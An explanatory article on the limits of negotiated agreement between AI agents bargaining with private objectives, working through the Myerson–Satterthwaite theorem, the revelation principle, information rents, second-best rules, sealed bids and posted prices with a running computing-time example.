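# Limits of negotiated agreement among AI agents with private objectives

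## What it means for AI agents to bargain with private objectives

When AI agents negotiate, software makes and answers offers on behalf of people or organisations. An AI agent here is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task over many steps without asking for approval at each one. The person or organisation it bargains for is its principal. The principal tells the agent what to get and how much it may concede, and the other side sees none of these instructions. Economists have studied the same situation between human traders for decades and have proved some limits on what such negotiations can achieve, however capable the negotiators are.

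Firms already delegate bargaining to AI agents. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone also use such agents, and that the agreed terms are binding. Consumers may be next. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment in which Anthropic employees' agents traded real belongings. It also reports that Anthropic, before launching its own negotiating agents, is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other party.

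### What the other side cannot see

The simplest private fact is a reservation value, which is the lowest price a seller can accept, or the highest a buyer can pay, without losing by the deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests of language models around this value. Each agent knows its own limit but not its counterpart's, so neither knows at the start whether any price would suit both.

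Agents have more private information to hide when they negotiate over several issues. One buyer of computing time may care a lot about starting tonight and little about the price, while another has the opposite priorities. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) need three numbers to describe each agent's private information when two agents negotiate over just two assets.

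Deadlines matter too. A seller whose machines will stand idle from midnight will take less at eleven in the evening than at noon, and has good reason to hide this from the buyer. Liang and Xu point out that a principal who delegates the bargaining to an agent can write any level of patience into its prompt, whatever delay really costs the principal.

Finally, the goal itself may be private. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller who may hold its agent to a revenue target or a discount limit, and a buyer who may impose a spending cap or a minimum surplus. The two agents may also hold different estimates of what the good is worth, and Xie shows that this can block a trade even when they share the same idea of fairness. Suppose both agents know that the seller's cost is $20, and both insist on splitting the gain equally. If the seller's agent thinks the good is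 worth $80 to the buyer, it demands $50. If the buyer's agent thinks it is worth $60, it offers $40. Neither agent's mandate allows any other price, so they make no deal, even though a price of $45 would have profited both sides by either estimate.

### A block of computing time

One small case can introduce most of the theory. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent bargain over a block of computing time. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 dollars. Each agent knows its own figure but only the range of the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) worked through the same case, with values from 0 to 1, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*.

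If the seller's cost is 30 dollars and the buyer's value is 70, a trade creates 40 dollars of value, called the gains from trade. The price only determines how the two sides divide it. At 50 dollars each side gets 20, and at 65 the seller gets 35 and the buyer 5. If the cost is 70 and the value 30, no price benefits both sides, so the right result is no deal.

The first best is the expected gain if every worthwhile trade, and no other, took place. A buyer whose value is 70 dollars, for example, meets a seller with a lower cost in 70 percent of encounters, and the gain in those encounters averages 35 dollars, so the expected gain per encounter is 24.50 dollars. For a buyer with value v, the expected gain is v²/200, and its average over all values from 0 to 100 is one sixth of 100, or 16.67 dollars. This average counts as zero the half of encounters in which there is nothing to gain. In the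 other half, the gain averages 33.33 dollars.

Two agents could reach 16.67 by honestly reporting their figures to a neutral program that orders a trade whenever the value exceeds the cost and sets the price halfway between them. Every worthwhile trade would then happen. But a seller with a cost of 30 who expects an honest buyer can expect more profit by overstating its cost. If it reports 30, it sells in 70 percent of encounters at an average price of 47.50, for an expected profit of 12.25 dollars. If it reports 50, it sells in only half of encounters, but at an average price of 62.50, for an expected profit of 16.25 dollars.

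Misreporting is profitable for a reason that has little to do with these particular numbers. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the Nobel Prize's introduction for the public, explains it well. Suppose the seller raises its claimed cost from $30 to $31. It loses the sale only to buyers with values between $30 and $31, whom it meets once in a hundred encounters and from whom it would have earned about 25 cents. In 69 encounters out of a hundred, the sale still goes through and brings in 50 cents more. So the seller inflates its cost, and by the same reasoning the buyer understates its value. When both do this, they miss trades that both would have wanted.

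### What one can ask of a set of rules

A mechanism is any set of rules that turns the agents' messages into an outcome and payments. The halfway rule and free haggling in a chat window are both mechanisms. In free haggling, the rule is that the agents have a deal once one accepts the other's offer.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting its private information. The halfway rule fails this test, since 16.25 is more than 12.25. A posted price of 50 dollars, which both sides can only accept or refuse, passes it: a seller with a cost of 30 earns 20 dollars whenever the buyer accepts too, and pretending to have a higher cost could only lose it the sale. (It also misses every trade in which both figures lie on the same side of 50.)

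The participation constraint requires that no agent expects to lose by taking part. A rule that orders a trade at 50 dollars in every encounter can violate it. Nobody can gain from lying under this rule, because reports don't affect the outcome, but a seller with a cost of 80 dollars would lose 30 dollars each time and so will stay away. Myerson and Satterthwaite apply the constraint when an agent knows its own figure but not yet the other's. An agent may therefore lose in a particular encounter, as long as it does not expect to lose on average.

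Budget balance means that the mechanism needs no outside money. This rules out, for example, a mechanism in which the buyer pays the cost the seller reports and the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Neither agent's report affects the price it pays or receives, so neither gains by lying, every worthwhile trade happens, and nobody loses by joining. But if the cost is $30 and the value is $70, the buyer pays $30 and the seller receives $70, so someone else must supply the other $40.

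Those 40 dollars are what the mechanism must pay for honest reports. An information rent is the gain that a mechanism must leave to an agent so that it does not misreport. Suppose the rules carry out every worthwhile trade and a buyer has a value of 70. If it reported 69 instead, it would get the block in 69 percent of encounters, for the same payments as a buyer whose value really is 69, but each block would be worth a dollar more to it. The rules must therefore leave it at least 69 cents more than they leave the buyer with a value of 69. Adding up such steps from 0 to 70, in ever smaller increments, gives a rent of 24.50 dollars, which is the entire gain that this buyer's trades create. Averaged over all buyers, the rent is 16.67 dollars. A textbook section, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, derives this figure and finds the same for the seller. Two honest agents would therefore need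 twice the first best between them, and this shortfall is the reason for the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem on the limits of voluntary trade.

### Why one theorem can cover every negotiation

In the procedures described so far, agents only report numbers. Real agents also write paragraphs, bluff, cite rival offers and make new proposals after forty messages. No form of conversation avoids the problem if the agents respond optimally to each other. By the revelation principle, any outcome they reach by talking can also be reached by a truthful direct mechanism, in which each agent only reports its private information, once and in confidence. The proof is short enough to follow on the example.

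1. Take any negotiation, and suppose that it is in equilibrium, meaning that each agent's strategy is the best reply to the other's. A strategy is a complete plan: given the agent's private figure and everything it has heard so far, it determines the next message. Under the halfway rule, for instance, there is an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus 25 dollars, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 8.33.
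2. Give both plans to a neutral third party, and let each agent privately report its figure.
3. The third party works out what the plans would have done with these figures and carries out the result. Reports of 30 and 70 lead to an ask of 45 and an offer of 55, so the block changes hands at 50. Reports of 30 and 50 lead to an ask of 45 and an offer of 41.67, and there is no trade. Both results are the same as in the original negotiation.
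4. Now suppose that the seller could gain by reporting 40 when its cost is 30. Then it could have gained in the original negotiation by bargaining as if its cost were 40, and its plan was not a best reply after all. In the words of Myerson and Satterthwaite, it would have had "an incentive to lie to himself".

The agents no longer need to exaggerate because the third party now does it for them. The revelation principle helps establish what agents cannot achieve, and is not a proposal for how to run a marketplace. If no truthful direct mechanism achieves some result, then no chat protocol, sequence of offers or auction format achieves it in equilibrium either. One can therefore check a list of inequalities that express honesty and willingness to take part, instead of searching through every possible conversation.

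Myerson (2007) describes a negotiation with three equilibria in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. The seller's cost is either 0 or 80 dollars, the buyer's value is either 20 or 100, and a mediator proposes the price halfway between the cost and value they report. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a cost of 0 expects 30 dollars from honesty and 45 from claiming 80. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer tells the truth, which amounts to a posted price of 90. Another is the mirror image, with a price of 10. In the third, a low-cost seller and a high-value buyer each lie 60 percent of the time, and when they meet they trade only 64 percent of the time. Each equilibrium has its own truthful equivalent. The revelation principle can therefore be used to determine which results are reachable, but someone who sets up a negotiation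 cannot tell from the rules alone which of them the agents will reach.

The principle also depends on equilibrium. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, shows that it fails for "level-k" reasoners, who in this standard model think only a fixed number of steps ahead about what others will do. Language models may well resemble these reasoners more than the theory's ideal traders, and agents outside equilibrium can do better than the theoretical limit. Two naively honest agents under the halfway rule, for example, would collect the full 16.67 dollars. This result would probably not last, because the principal of the seller with a cost of 30 could raise its expected profit from 12.25 to 16.25 dollars by switching to an agent that shades, and the buyer's principal has the same temptation. The limits therefore matter most where principals choose and tune their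 agents for profit, as firms presumably do.

### Three ways a deal can fail

Ending an encounter without a deal can be the right outcome. In the example, half of all encounters should end without one, so a pair of agents that reached a deal in 80 percent of encounters would be making deals that leave one side worse off in at least 30 percent of all encounters. When something does go wrong, the remedy depends on which of three causes is responsible.

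The agents may simply bargain badly. Bergemann and colleagues describe language models that accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists. Liang and Xu studied 9,840 negotiations between language models. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Better models help, as does a check that compares the price with the principal's limit before the agent may accept.

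Or the agents may bargain well, but strategically. When the seller with a cost of 30 asks for 45 and the buyer with a value of 50 offers 41.67, they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 20 dollars, though neither made a mistake given what it knew. A more capable model would not fix this, because it would shade its offers just as much, or more precisely. To recover part of the loss, somebody has to change the bargaining rules or give up one of the conditions the rules satisfy, for example by bringing in outside money.

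Agents may also reach an agreement that nobody enforces. Suppose they settle on 50 dollars, but another customer offers 80 an hour later and the seller's agent withdraws. Much of the theory sets this problem aside. Myerson, for example, assumes for simplicity that traders carry out whatever the mediator recommends as long as the trade leaves neither worse off. Nothing guarantees this in a conversation between two programs, and it may not even be clear which sentence was a commitment. Bergemann and colleagues had to separate formal offers from ordinary messages in their simulator because, in free dialogue, a price could be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market.

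## Check whether a fully efficient agreement is possible

Someone who sets up a negotiation should first find out whether any rules at all could carry out every worthwhile trade. For one seller and one buyer, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem of 1983 usually settles the matter, and the answer is usually no. The theorem applies under four conditions:

- One seller can sell one indivisible good to one buyer.
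- The seller's cost and the buyer's value are private and statistically independent.
- Each figure can fall anywhere in a continuous range, with some probability in every part of it, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their expected profit.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can carry out every worthwhile trade and no others while being incentive compatible, satisfying the participation constraint, and using no outside money.

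Any three of these four properties can go together, so a version of the theorem that leaves some out can mislead. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which has people and language models trade coloured chips, says that bargaining under partial information has no efficient, incentive-compatible solutions. But a mechanism can be both efficient and incentive-compatible if an outsider pays for it, like the earlier one that cost 40 dollars when the figures were 30 and 70. Myerson and Satterthwaite also credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with earlier mechanisms that are efficient and truthful and need no outside money, but an agent that already knows its own figure may expect to lose by joining one.

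### Why the rents exceed the gains

In the running example, the rents were twice the gains from trade. The general proof compares the same two quantities. F(t) is the probability that the seller's cost is below t, and G(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is below t.

1. Honesty fixes how fast an agent's profit must rise. In the running example, a buyer with a value of 70 had to be left at least 69 cents more than a buyer with a value of 69. The buyer with a value of 69 must not gain by reporting 70 either, which limits the difference from above. As the steps shrink, the two limits meet: profit rises with value at a rate equal to the probability of getting the block. Payments can shift the whole profit curve up or down but cannot change its slope.
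2. Under the efficient rule, a buyer with value t gets the block whenever the cost is below t, so its profit rises at the rate F(t). By the same argument, a seller's profit rises at the rate 1 − G(t) as its cost falls.
3. Every buyer with a value above t collects the step at t, and such buyers make up a share 1 − G(t) of the total. The average buyer's rent is therefore the product F(t)(1 − G(t)), added up over all t from the lowest possible value upwards. The average seller's rent is the same product, added up over all t as far as the highest possible cost.
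4. The gains from trade are a sum of the same steps. If the cost is 30 and the value is 70, the gain is one dollar for each dollar between 30 and 70. A given t lies between cost and value with probability F(t)(1 − G(t)), so the first best is this product added up over all t.
5. Each step counts once in the gains. In the rents, a step counts once if it lies outside the overlap of the two ranges and twice if it lies inside, because there both the buyer and the seller must receive it.

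The rents therefore exceed the gains by

shortfall = ∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt, taken from the lowest possible value to the highest possible cost.

A fully efficient agreement requires an outside subsidy whenever the range of possible buyer values overlaps the range of possible seller costs. A buyer with the lowest value and a seller with the highest cost must at least break even, or they will not take part, so the mechanism cannot reduce the subsidy by lowering everyone's profit.

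In the running example, the product is t/100 × (1 − t/100), and adding it up from 0 to 100 gives 16.67 dollars per encounter. Because the two ranges coincide, every step counts toward both the outside payment and the first-best gain, so the payment has to be as large as the entire gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that this is the smallest subsidy that works, whether the outsider pays a fixed sum or makes the payment depend on the reports.

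### The budget, trade by trade

The same accounting shows which trades a mechanism can afford. Suppose the rules let a buyer with a value of 70 have the block. Buyers with higher values could imitate this buyer, so the rules must now leave each of them a little more. In the example, 30 percent of buyers have values above 70, against one percent for each dollar of the range, so the extra rents come to 30 dollars for each sale to a buyer at 70. For the budget, this sale brings in only 70 − 30 = 40 dollars. Economists call this reduced figure the virtual value. A seller's virtual cost is its cost plus the extra rents that its sale creates for sellers with lower costs:

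virtual value = v − (1 − G(v))/g(v)

virtual cost = c + F(c)/f(c)

Here g and f are the probability densities of value and cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a rule for when to trade is feasible on two conditions. A higher value or a lower cost must never reduce an agent's chance of a trade, and average virtual value must be at least average virtual cost over the trades the rule carries out. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that it makes no difference whether payments have to balance in every encounter or only on average.

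For computing time, the virtual value is 2v − 100 and the virtual cost is 2c, so each trade adds 100 dollars less than twice its gain to the budget. A trade between a seller with a cost of 30 dollars and a buyer with a value of 70 dollars has a gain of 40 dollars, but it takes 20 dollars out of the budget. A trade with a gain of 80 dollars adds 60 dollars. The budget balances only if the average gain per completed trade is at least 50 dollars, and under the first best the average is 33.33 dollars.

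That threshold is useful in a simulation, where the tester knows both figures. If strategic agents seem to close nearly every worthwhile deal, at an average gain of 35 dollars, then someone is subsidizing the deals, some agents expect to lose by taking part, or at least one agent could earn more by bargaining differently.

### Two cases with only two possible figures

The theorem assumes continuous ranges, but a seller may have only two kinds of machine and a buyer only two kinds of job. Full efficiency is then sometimes possible, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check. In both cases below, each side's possible figures are equally likely and independent of the other side's.

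| Dollars per encounter | Cost 0 or 60, value 40 or 100 | Cost 0 or 80, value 20 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from trade | 45 | 35 |
| Buyer's rent | 15 | 20 |
| Seller's rent | 15 | 20 |
| Left over | 15 | −5 |

In the first case, three of the four possible pairs should trade, with gains of 40, 100 and 40 dollars, so the average gain over all four pairs is 45 dollars. A buyer with a value of 100 could claim a value of 40. It would then get the block half the time, when the cost is 0, and each time it would be 60 dollars better off than a buyer whose value really is 40. The buyer must therefore earn at least 30 dollars on average by being honest. Half of all buyers have a value of 100, so the average rent across buyers is 15 dollars. By the same reasoning, the average rent across sellers is also 15 dollars.

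Suitable prices are $40 when the reported cost and value are $0 and $40, $50 when they are $0 and $100, and $60 when they are $60 and $100. A seller with a cost of $0 then expects to gain $45 from honesty and $30 from claiming a cost of $60. A buyer with a value of $100 likewise expects $45 from honesty and $30 from claiming a value of $40. Neither side ever trades at a loss. The halfway rule would fail in this case because it sets prices of $20, $50 and $80. The low-cost seller would expect $35 from honesty and $40 from the lie. The failure of one pricing rule is therefore little evidence about whether others would work.

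The second case comes from Myerson's Nobel lecture. The worthwhile trades now yield 20, 100 and 20 dollars, and a successful lie is worth 80 dollars. The rents come to 40 dollars and the gains to 35, so no set of prices can make the agreement fully efficient. The best Myerson's mediator can do is let one in six of the trades that yield 20 dollars fall through. The boundary between the two cases is where the seller's cost is 0 or 75 dollars and the buyer's value is 25 or 100, which makes rents and gains both 37.50.

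Full efficiency can depend on such gaps between the possible figures. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4 dollars and the buyer's value is 0 or 3. A posted price of 2 dollars is fully efficient here because it carries out the only worthwhile trade. If every figure in between has even a tiny probability, no mechanism is fully efficient. The loss is small in practice, since the posted price of 2 dollars would still miss only the rare trades that involve the unlikely figures.

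### A checklist of the assumptions

The remaining conditions are easiest to check as questions about the negotiation at hand.

1. Do the ranges overlap? If every possible cost is below every possible value, a single posted price between them is enough. With costs from 0 to 40 dollars and values from 60 to 100, a price of 50 always suits both sides. A slight overlap already rules out full efficiency, though the damage can be small. With costs from 0 to 100 and values from 90 to 190, a posted price of 95 still collects about 95 percent of the first best.

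2. Does each agent know what the good is worth to its own principal? If the seller's agent knows that the machines often crash, its willingness to sell cheaply is bad news for the buyer. The values are then no longer private in the theorem's sense, and the calculations above do not apply.

3. Are both sides risk neutral? Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk averse enough, if their wealth has a strong enough effect on what they will pay, or if their private information matters little enough to them. Roughly, a seller that overstates its cost gambles a likely sale on a better price, and a cautious seller needs less of a reward to leave the gamble alone. It is the principal's caution that counts here. A retailer whose agents settle thousands of small supply contracts has little reason to be cautious about any one of them,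 so this exception is more likely to help somebody who is selling a house.

4. Do the agents know the odds? The theorem assumes that each side can put probabilities on the other's figures. Some people and firms are ambiguity averse, which means that when they cannot tell which probabilities are right, they prepare for the worst of them. Alexander Wolitzky showed in 2016 that traders of this kind, who know little beyond each other's average value, can sometimes trade efficiently. A principal could write such caution into its agent's instructions, but if it cares about average profit, it would often do better to collect data on past deals.

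5. Is the good indivisible? Computing time comes in hours, so the agents could agree on part of the block. This sometimes helps. The 2015 version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a result of McAfee's from 1991, by which efficient trade can be possible if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party can absorb any imbalance in the payments. But *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002) extends the theorem to divisible goods and finds that, for a standard class of preferences, even the best equilibrium of any mechanism is biased towards leaving things as they are.

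6. Are there really only two traders, free to walk away and without outside money? With many buyers and sellers the loss shrinks towards zero, and subsidies, shared ownership or compulsory participation can remove it even for two.

### When one figure gives a clue to the other

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and its failure can in principle be useful. In the case that fell 5 dollars short, the seller's cost was 0 or 80 dollars and the buyer's value was 20 or 100. Suppose that urgent buyers tend to arrive at night, when the seller's machines are idle. A buyer with a value of 100 then meets a seller with a cost of 0 in 60 percent of encounters, and a buyer with a value of 20 does so in only 40 percent. The average gain is 38 dollars, but the usual rents total 48, so ordinary prices still fail.

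But the buyer's value now affects the cost it expects the seller to have, so a designer can attach a bet to the buyer's report. A buyer that reports 20 wins 20 dollars if the seller reports a cost of 80, and loses 30 dollars if the seller reports 0. A buyer that truly has a value of 20 wins 60 percent of the time and breaks even on average. A buyer with a value of 100 that reports 20 wins only 40 percent of the time and loses 10 dollars on average. If a seller that reports 80 has to take the matching bet, the rents fall from 48 dollars to 38, which exactly equals the gain from trade. Every worthwhile trade can then go ahead, and a third party that takes the other side of the bets breaks even on average.

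Crémer and McLean proved in 1988 that charges of this kind can work when there are finitely many possible values, and McAfee and Reny extended the result to continuous ranges in 1992. McAfee explains in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) that the charge uses one party's information to take away nearly all of the other's rent.

In theory, which sets no limit on payments, even a faint correlation removes the problem. Few designers could use this result, because a weaker correlation requires larger bets. If the percentages were 51 and 49 instead of 60 and 40, the stakes would have to rise to about 135 and 140 dollars. A buyer would then risk seven times what the block is worth to it, which an agent with an ordinary spending cap could not accept.

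The designer must also know the percentages almost exactly. If a buyer with a value of 20 actually met a cost of 0 half the time instead of 49 percent of the time, it would expect to lose 2.75 dollars on the bet and would stay away. An agent's private figure must provide information about the other side beyond what both agents already know, so a market price that both can see does not supply the correlation.

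### Would cleverer agents escape the limit?

The economist Ronald Coase is associated with the idea that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient agreement, whoever holds the rights at first. Several writers expect AI agents to bring bargaining closer to costless. ARIA (2026), a British public funder of research, describes AI as collapsing the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a delivery truck's agent that either pays residents a fee for its diesel fumes or takes another route. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that an agent can run many negotiations at once and continue them far longer than a person would. If two agents can exchange thousands of messages for a few cents, it seems odd that they would ever miss a worthwhile trade.

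The proof, however, already assumes free and instant communication, because through the revelation principle it covers agents that report to a perfect third party. The rents arise from what an agent could gain by misreporting, and faster messages do not change that. Under the halfway rule, a seller with a cost of 30 that faces an honest buyer gains 4 dollars by reporting 50, however long the negotiation takes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes the lost trades to a mathematical impossibility rather than to any particular design. Greater intelligence doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes agents that find their best strategy without error. The only exception would be agents that stay honest at their principals' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects that as systems become more capable, their reasons for keeping information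 private will limit the exchange of information more than technical constraints will.

Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices, and they list asymmetric information among the reasons why markets full of agents may remain inefficient. Much of the benefit they foresee is still compatible with the theorem, because it comes from negotiations that would be too expensive for people to conduct themselves. Two employees won't start a negotiation that would take 20 dollars' worth of working time if the expected gain is at most 16.67 dollars, but two agents that can do it for ten cents will, and most of their gain would not otherwise have existed.

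Krier proposes a remedy for strategic demands. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that honesty is then the best policy, since padding the number risks the deal without raising the payout. That is right for a homeowner whose entry doesn't affect the price, but if everyone has to agree, somebody's entry does. A lone homeowner, for example, is just a seller who names a price. If the homeowner's cost is $30 and the developer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, an honest entry of $30 earns no profit, while an entry of $65 earns $12.25 on average.

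*An experimental study of the effect of private information* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) compared pairs of people who bargained with complete information about each other with pairs who had private information. The pairs with private information reached significantly less efficient outcomes, and McKelvey and Page rejected Coase's prediction for them in favour of a generalised form of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The experiment cannot show how large the loss would be between AI agents, because people make mistakes that the best agents may not make.

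The bias towards the status quo also matters for Krier's truck example. Krier concedes that the initial rights affect the outcome, because rich and poor residents can't pay the same and because people ask more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* assumes preferences that don't depend on wealth, and the bias still appears. Too few trucks will get through if residents start with a right to clean air, and too many if trucks start with a right of way. Whoever assigns the rights therefore influences how much pollution there is, as well as who pays for it, even if every agent bargains perfectly.

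Less private information would help. Suppose agents could use past deals to predict each other's figures to within ten dollars, and both sides knew it. In most encounters, the ranges of possible figures would no longer overlap, so a posted price would be enough. The agents would miss trades only when their figures were close and little was at stake. But principals have good reason to make themselves hard to predict.

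Verifying one side's figure is enough in theory. If an auditor can confirm the seller's cost, the rules can set the price equal to it. Only the buyer then needs a rent, and that rent of 16.67 dollars equals the total gains from trade, so every worthwhile trade happens without a subsidy. The seller earns nothing and will resist this rule. If the seller may name its own price, one with a cost of 30 dollars asks for 65 and turns away every buyer whose value is between 30 and 65.

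## Work out how much value must be lost

Even where no rules can carry out every worthwhile trade, the unavoidable loss may be too small to matter. In Myerson's case with two possible figures on each side, it is 1.67 dollars out of 35, or less than 5 percent. For the block of computing time it is 2.60 dollars out of 16.67, and for some distributions it comes close to half of the first best. Subtracting this loss from the first best gives the second best, which is the largest expected gains that any voluntary, self-financing procedure can reach when agents report strategically.

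### Spending the budget on the best trades

A designer finds the second best by spending a limited budget on the trades that yield the most gain per dollar. In the running example, every trade with a gain below 50 dollars takes money out of the budget. A trade with a gain of 40 dollars takes out 20 dollars, so it yields two dollars of gain for each dollar spent, while a trade with a gain of 20 dollars takes out 60 and yields only 33 cents per dollar. The designer should therefore start with the largest gains and work down until the money runs out.

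It runs out when the average gain per completed trade falls to 50 dollars. If every trade with a gain of at least k dollars goes through, the average gain is k + (100 − k)/3. This equals 50 when k is 25, so the best rule is to trade whenever the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 dollars.

For other distributions the cutoff need not be a fixed gap, but the principle is the same. Shi, Liu and Wan (2026), in *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade*, give the general form. The block changes hands when

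(v − c) + λ × (virtual value − virtual cost) ≥ 0,

where λ is the worth of a budget dollar, set just high enough for the budget to balance. This form applies if virtual values and virtual costs never fall as the underlying figures rise. In the example λ is one half. A cost of 30 and a value of 70 give 40 − 10 = 30, so the agents trade. A cost of 30 and a value of 50 give 20 − 30 = −10, so they don't.

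A gap of at least 25 dollars occurs in 28.1 percent of encounters. The gap in those encounters averages 50 dollars, so the expected gain per encounter is 14.06 dollars, or 84.4 percent of the first best. Nearly 44 percent of the worthwhile trades fail under this rule, but they are worth only 11.90 dollars on average, so counting missed deals makes the loss look much larger than it is.

### Sealed bids can reach the second best

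The halfway rule can achieve this result. Each agent submits any number it likes without seeing the other's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this sealed-bid game in 1983. In its best-known equilibrium, mentioned earlier, the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 8.33 dollars and the seller asks two thirds of its cost plus 25 dollars. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Suppose that the seller's ask rises in a straight line with its cost, so that every ask above some lowest ask L is equally likely. If the buyer offers b, the asks that it meets or beats average (L + b)/2. The price is halfway between b and the ask, so it averages (3b + L)/4.
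2. The buyer's chance of a trade is proportional to b − L. A buyer with value v therefore wants to make (v − (3b + L)/4) × (b − L) as large as possible.
3. Offering a dollar more wins some extra trades, but it also raises the average price by 75 cents on the trades that the buyer would have made anyway. The two effects balance at b = ⅔v + ⅓L.
4. The seller faces the mirror image of this problem. If H is the highest offer, its best ask is ⅔c + ⅓H.
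5. The lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of 0, so L = ⅓H. The highest offer comes from a buyer with a value of 100, so H = 66.67 + ⅓L. Together these give L = 25 and H = 75.

The offer then reaches the ask exactly when the value exceeds the cost by 25 dollars or more, which is the second-best rule. Each side expects a profit of 7.03 dollars. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary, self-financing mechanism does better in this example.

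The formulas give odd results at the extremes. For example, a seller with a cost of 90 would ask 85, which is less than its cost. The seller loses nothing by this, because no buyer offers more than 75 and so no trade happens. It could equally well stay out.

The same game also has much worse equilibria. Suppose the buyer's agent offers 90 dollars if its value is at least 90 and 0 otherwise, while the seller's agent asks 90 if its cost is at most 90 and 100 otherwise. Neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone, yet the expected gain is only 4.50 dollars. If the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks 100, they never trade, and this is also an equilibrium.

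Agents can also fail to reach any equilibrium because they misjudge each other. If each side expects the other to be honest, the buyer offers two thirds of its value and the seller asks two thirds of its cost plus 33.33 dollars. They then trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 50 dollars, and together they gain an average of 8.33 dollars, half of the first best.

### Posted prices and single offers

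A posted price of 50 dollars yields an expected 12.50 dollars, or 75 percent of the first best. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer by either side yields the same. A seller that makes the offer asks for a price halfway between its cost and 100 dollars, and the buyer accepts in a quarter of encounters.

| Procedure | Encounters with a trade | Expected gains | Share of first best | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
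|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (first best) | 50% | $16.67 | 100% | – | – |
| Sealed bids, straight-line equilibrium | 28.1% | $14.06 | 84.4% | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| Posted price of $50 | 25% | $12.50 | 75% | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Single offer by the seller | 25% | $12.50 | 75% | $8.33 | $4.17 |
| Single offer by the buyer | 25% | $12.50 | 75% | $4.17 | $8.33 |
| Sealed bids, each side expecting honesty | 12.5% | $8.33 | 50% | $4.17 | $4.17 |
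| Posted price of $90 | 9% | $4.50 | 27% | $4.05 | $0.45 |

The posted price of 50 dollars yields less value on average than sealed bids in the straight-line equilibrium, because it allows some trades with small gains and blocks some with large ones. If the seller's cost is 45 dollars and the buyer's value is 55, the agents trade at the posted price and gain 10 dollars in total. If the cost is 55 and the value is 95, the seller refuses, and the agents miss a gain of 40 dollars. With sealed bids, they would make the second trade but not the first.

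A posted price, however, works whatever the agents believe about each other. A seller with a cost of 30 dollars should accept 50 whether the buyer is honest, devious or badly programmed. Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2018) point out in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that a designer then doesn't need to guess whether the agents will compute an equilibrium correctly or which one they will settle on. In the example, the posted price yields 1.56 dollars less per encounter than the best possible result with sealed bids, but 4.17 dollars more than two agents achieve when they misjudge each other.

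Setting the price in advance, either at a fixed amount or by a random draw, is the only kind of procedure under which honesty is an agent's best policy whatever the other side reports, nobody ever loses by a trade, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. If the price depended on the buyer's report, the buyer's agent would choose whichever report got it the block at the lowest price. So the price cannot depend on the buyer's report, and by the same reasoning it cannot depend on the seller's. Hagerty and Rogerson proved this result in 1987. According to Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, their formal proofs cover smooth rules, rules without randomness, and rules that change in arbitrarily fine steps.

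The designer must know roughly where to set a posted price. McAfee showed that if the median cost is no higher than the median value, any price between the two medians collects at least half of the first best. Without that condition, even the best price can do badly. Suppose most values lie near $0 and most costs near $100, with values becoming about 2.7 times rarer for every $10 above 0 and costs about 2.7 times rarer for every $10 below 100. Each one-dollar interval in the range is then equally likely to lie above the cost and below the value, so the possible gains are spread evenly over the whole range. A single price allows only trades where the cost is below it and the value is above it, and the best one collects about a fifth of the first best. Blumrosen and Dobzinski used distributions of this kind to show that the best price's share can be arbitrarily close to zero.

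In that example, however, only about one encounter in 2,000 offers any gain from trade. Hartline reports a result by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues that the guarantee for a well-chosen price declines only slowly, with the logarithm of the odds, as worthwhile trades become rarer. So a sensible posted price rarely does very badly when a fair share of encounters should end in a deal.

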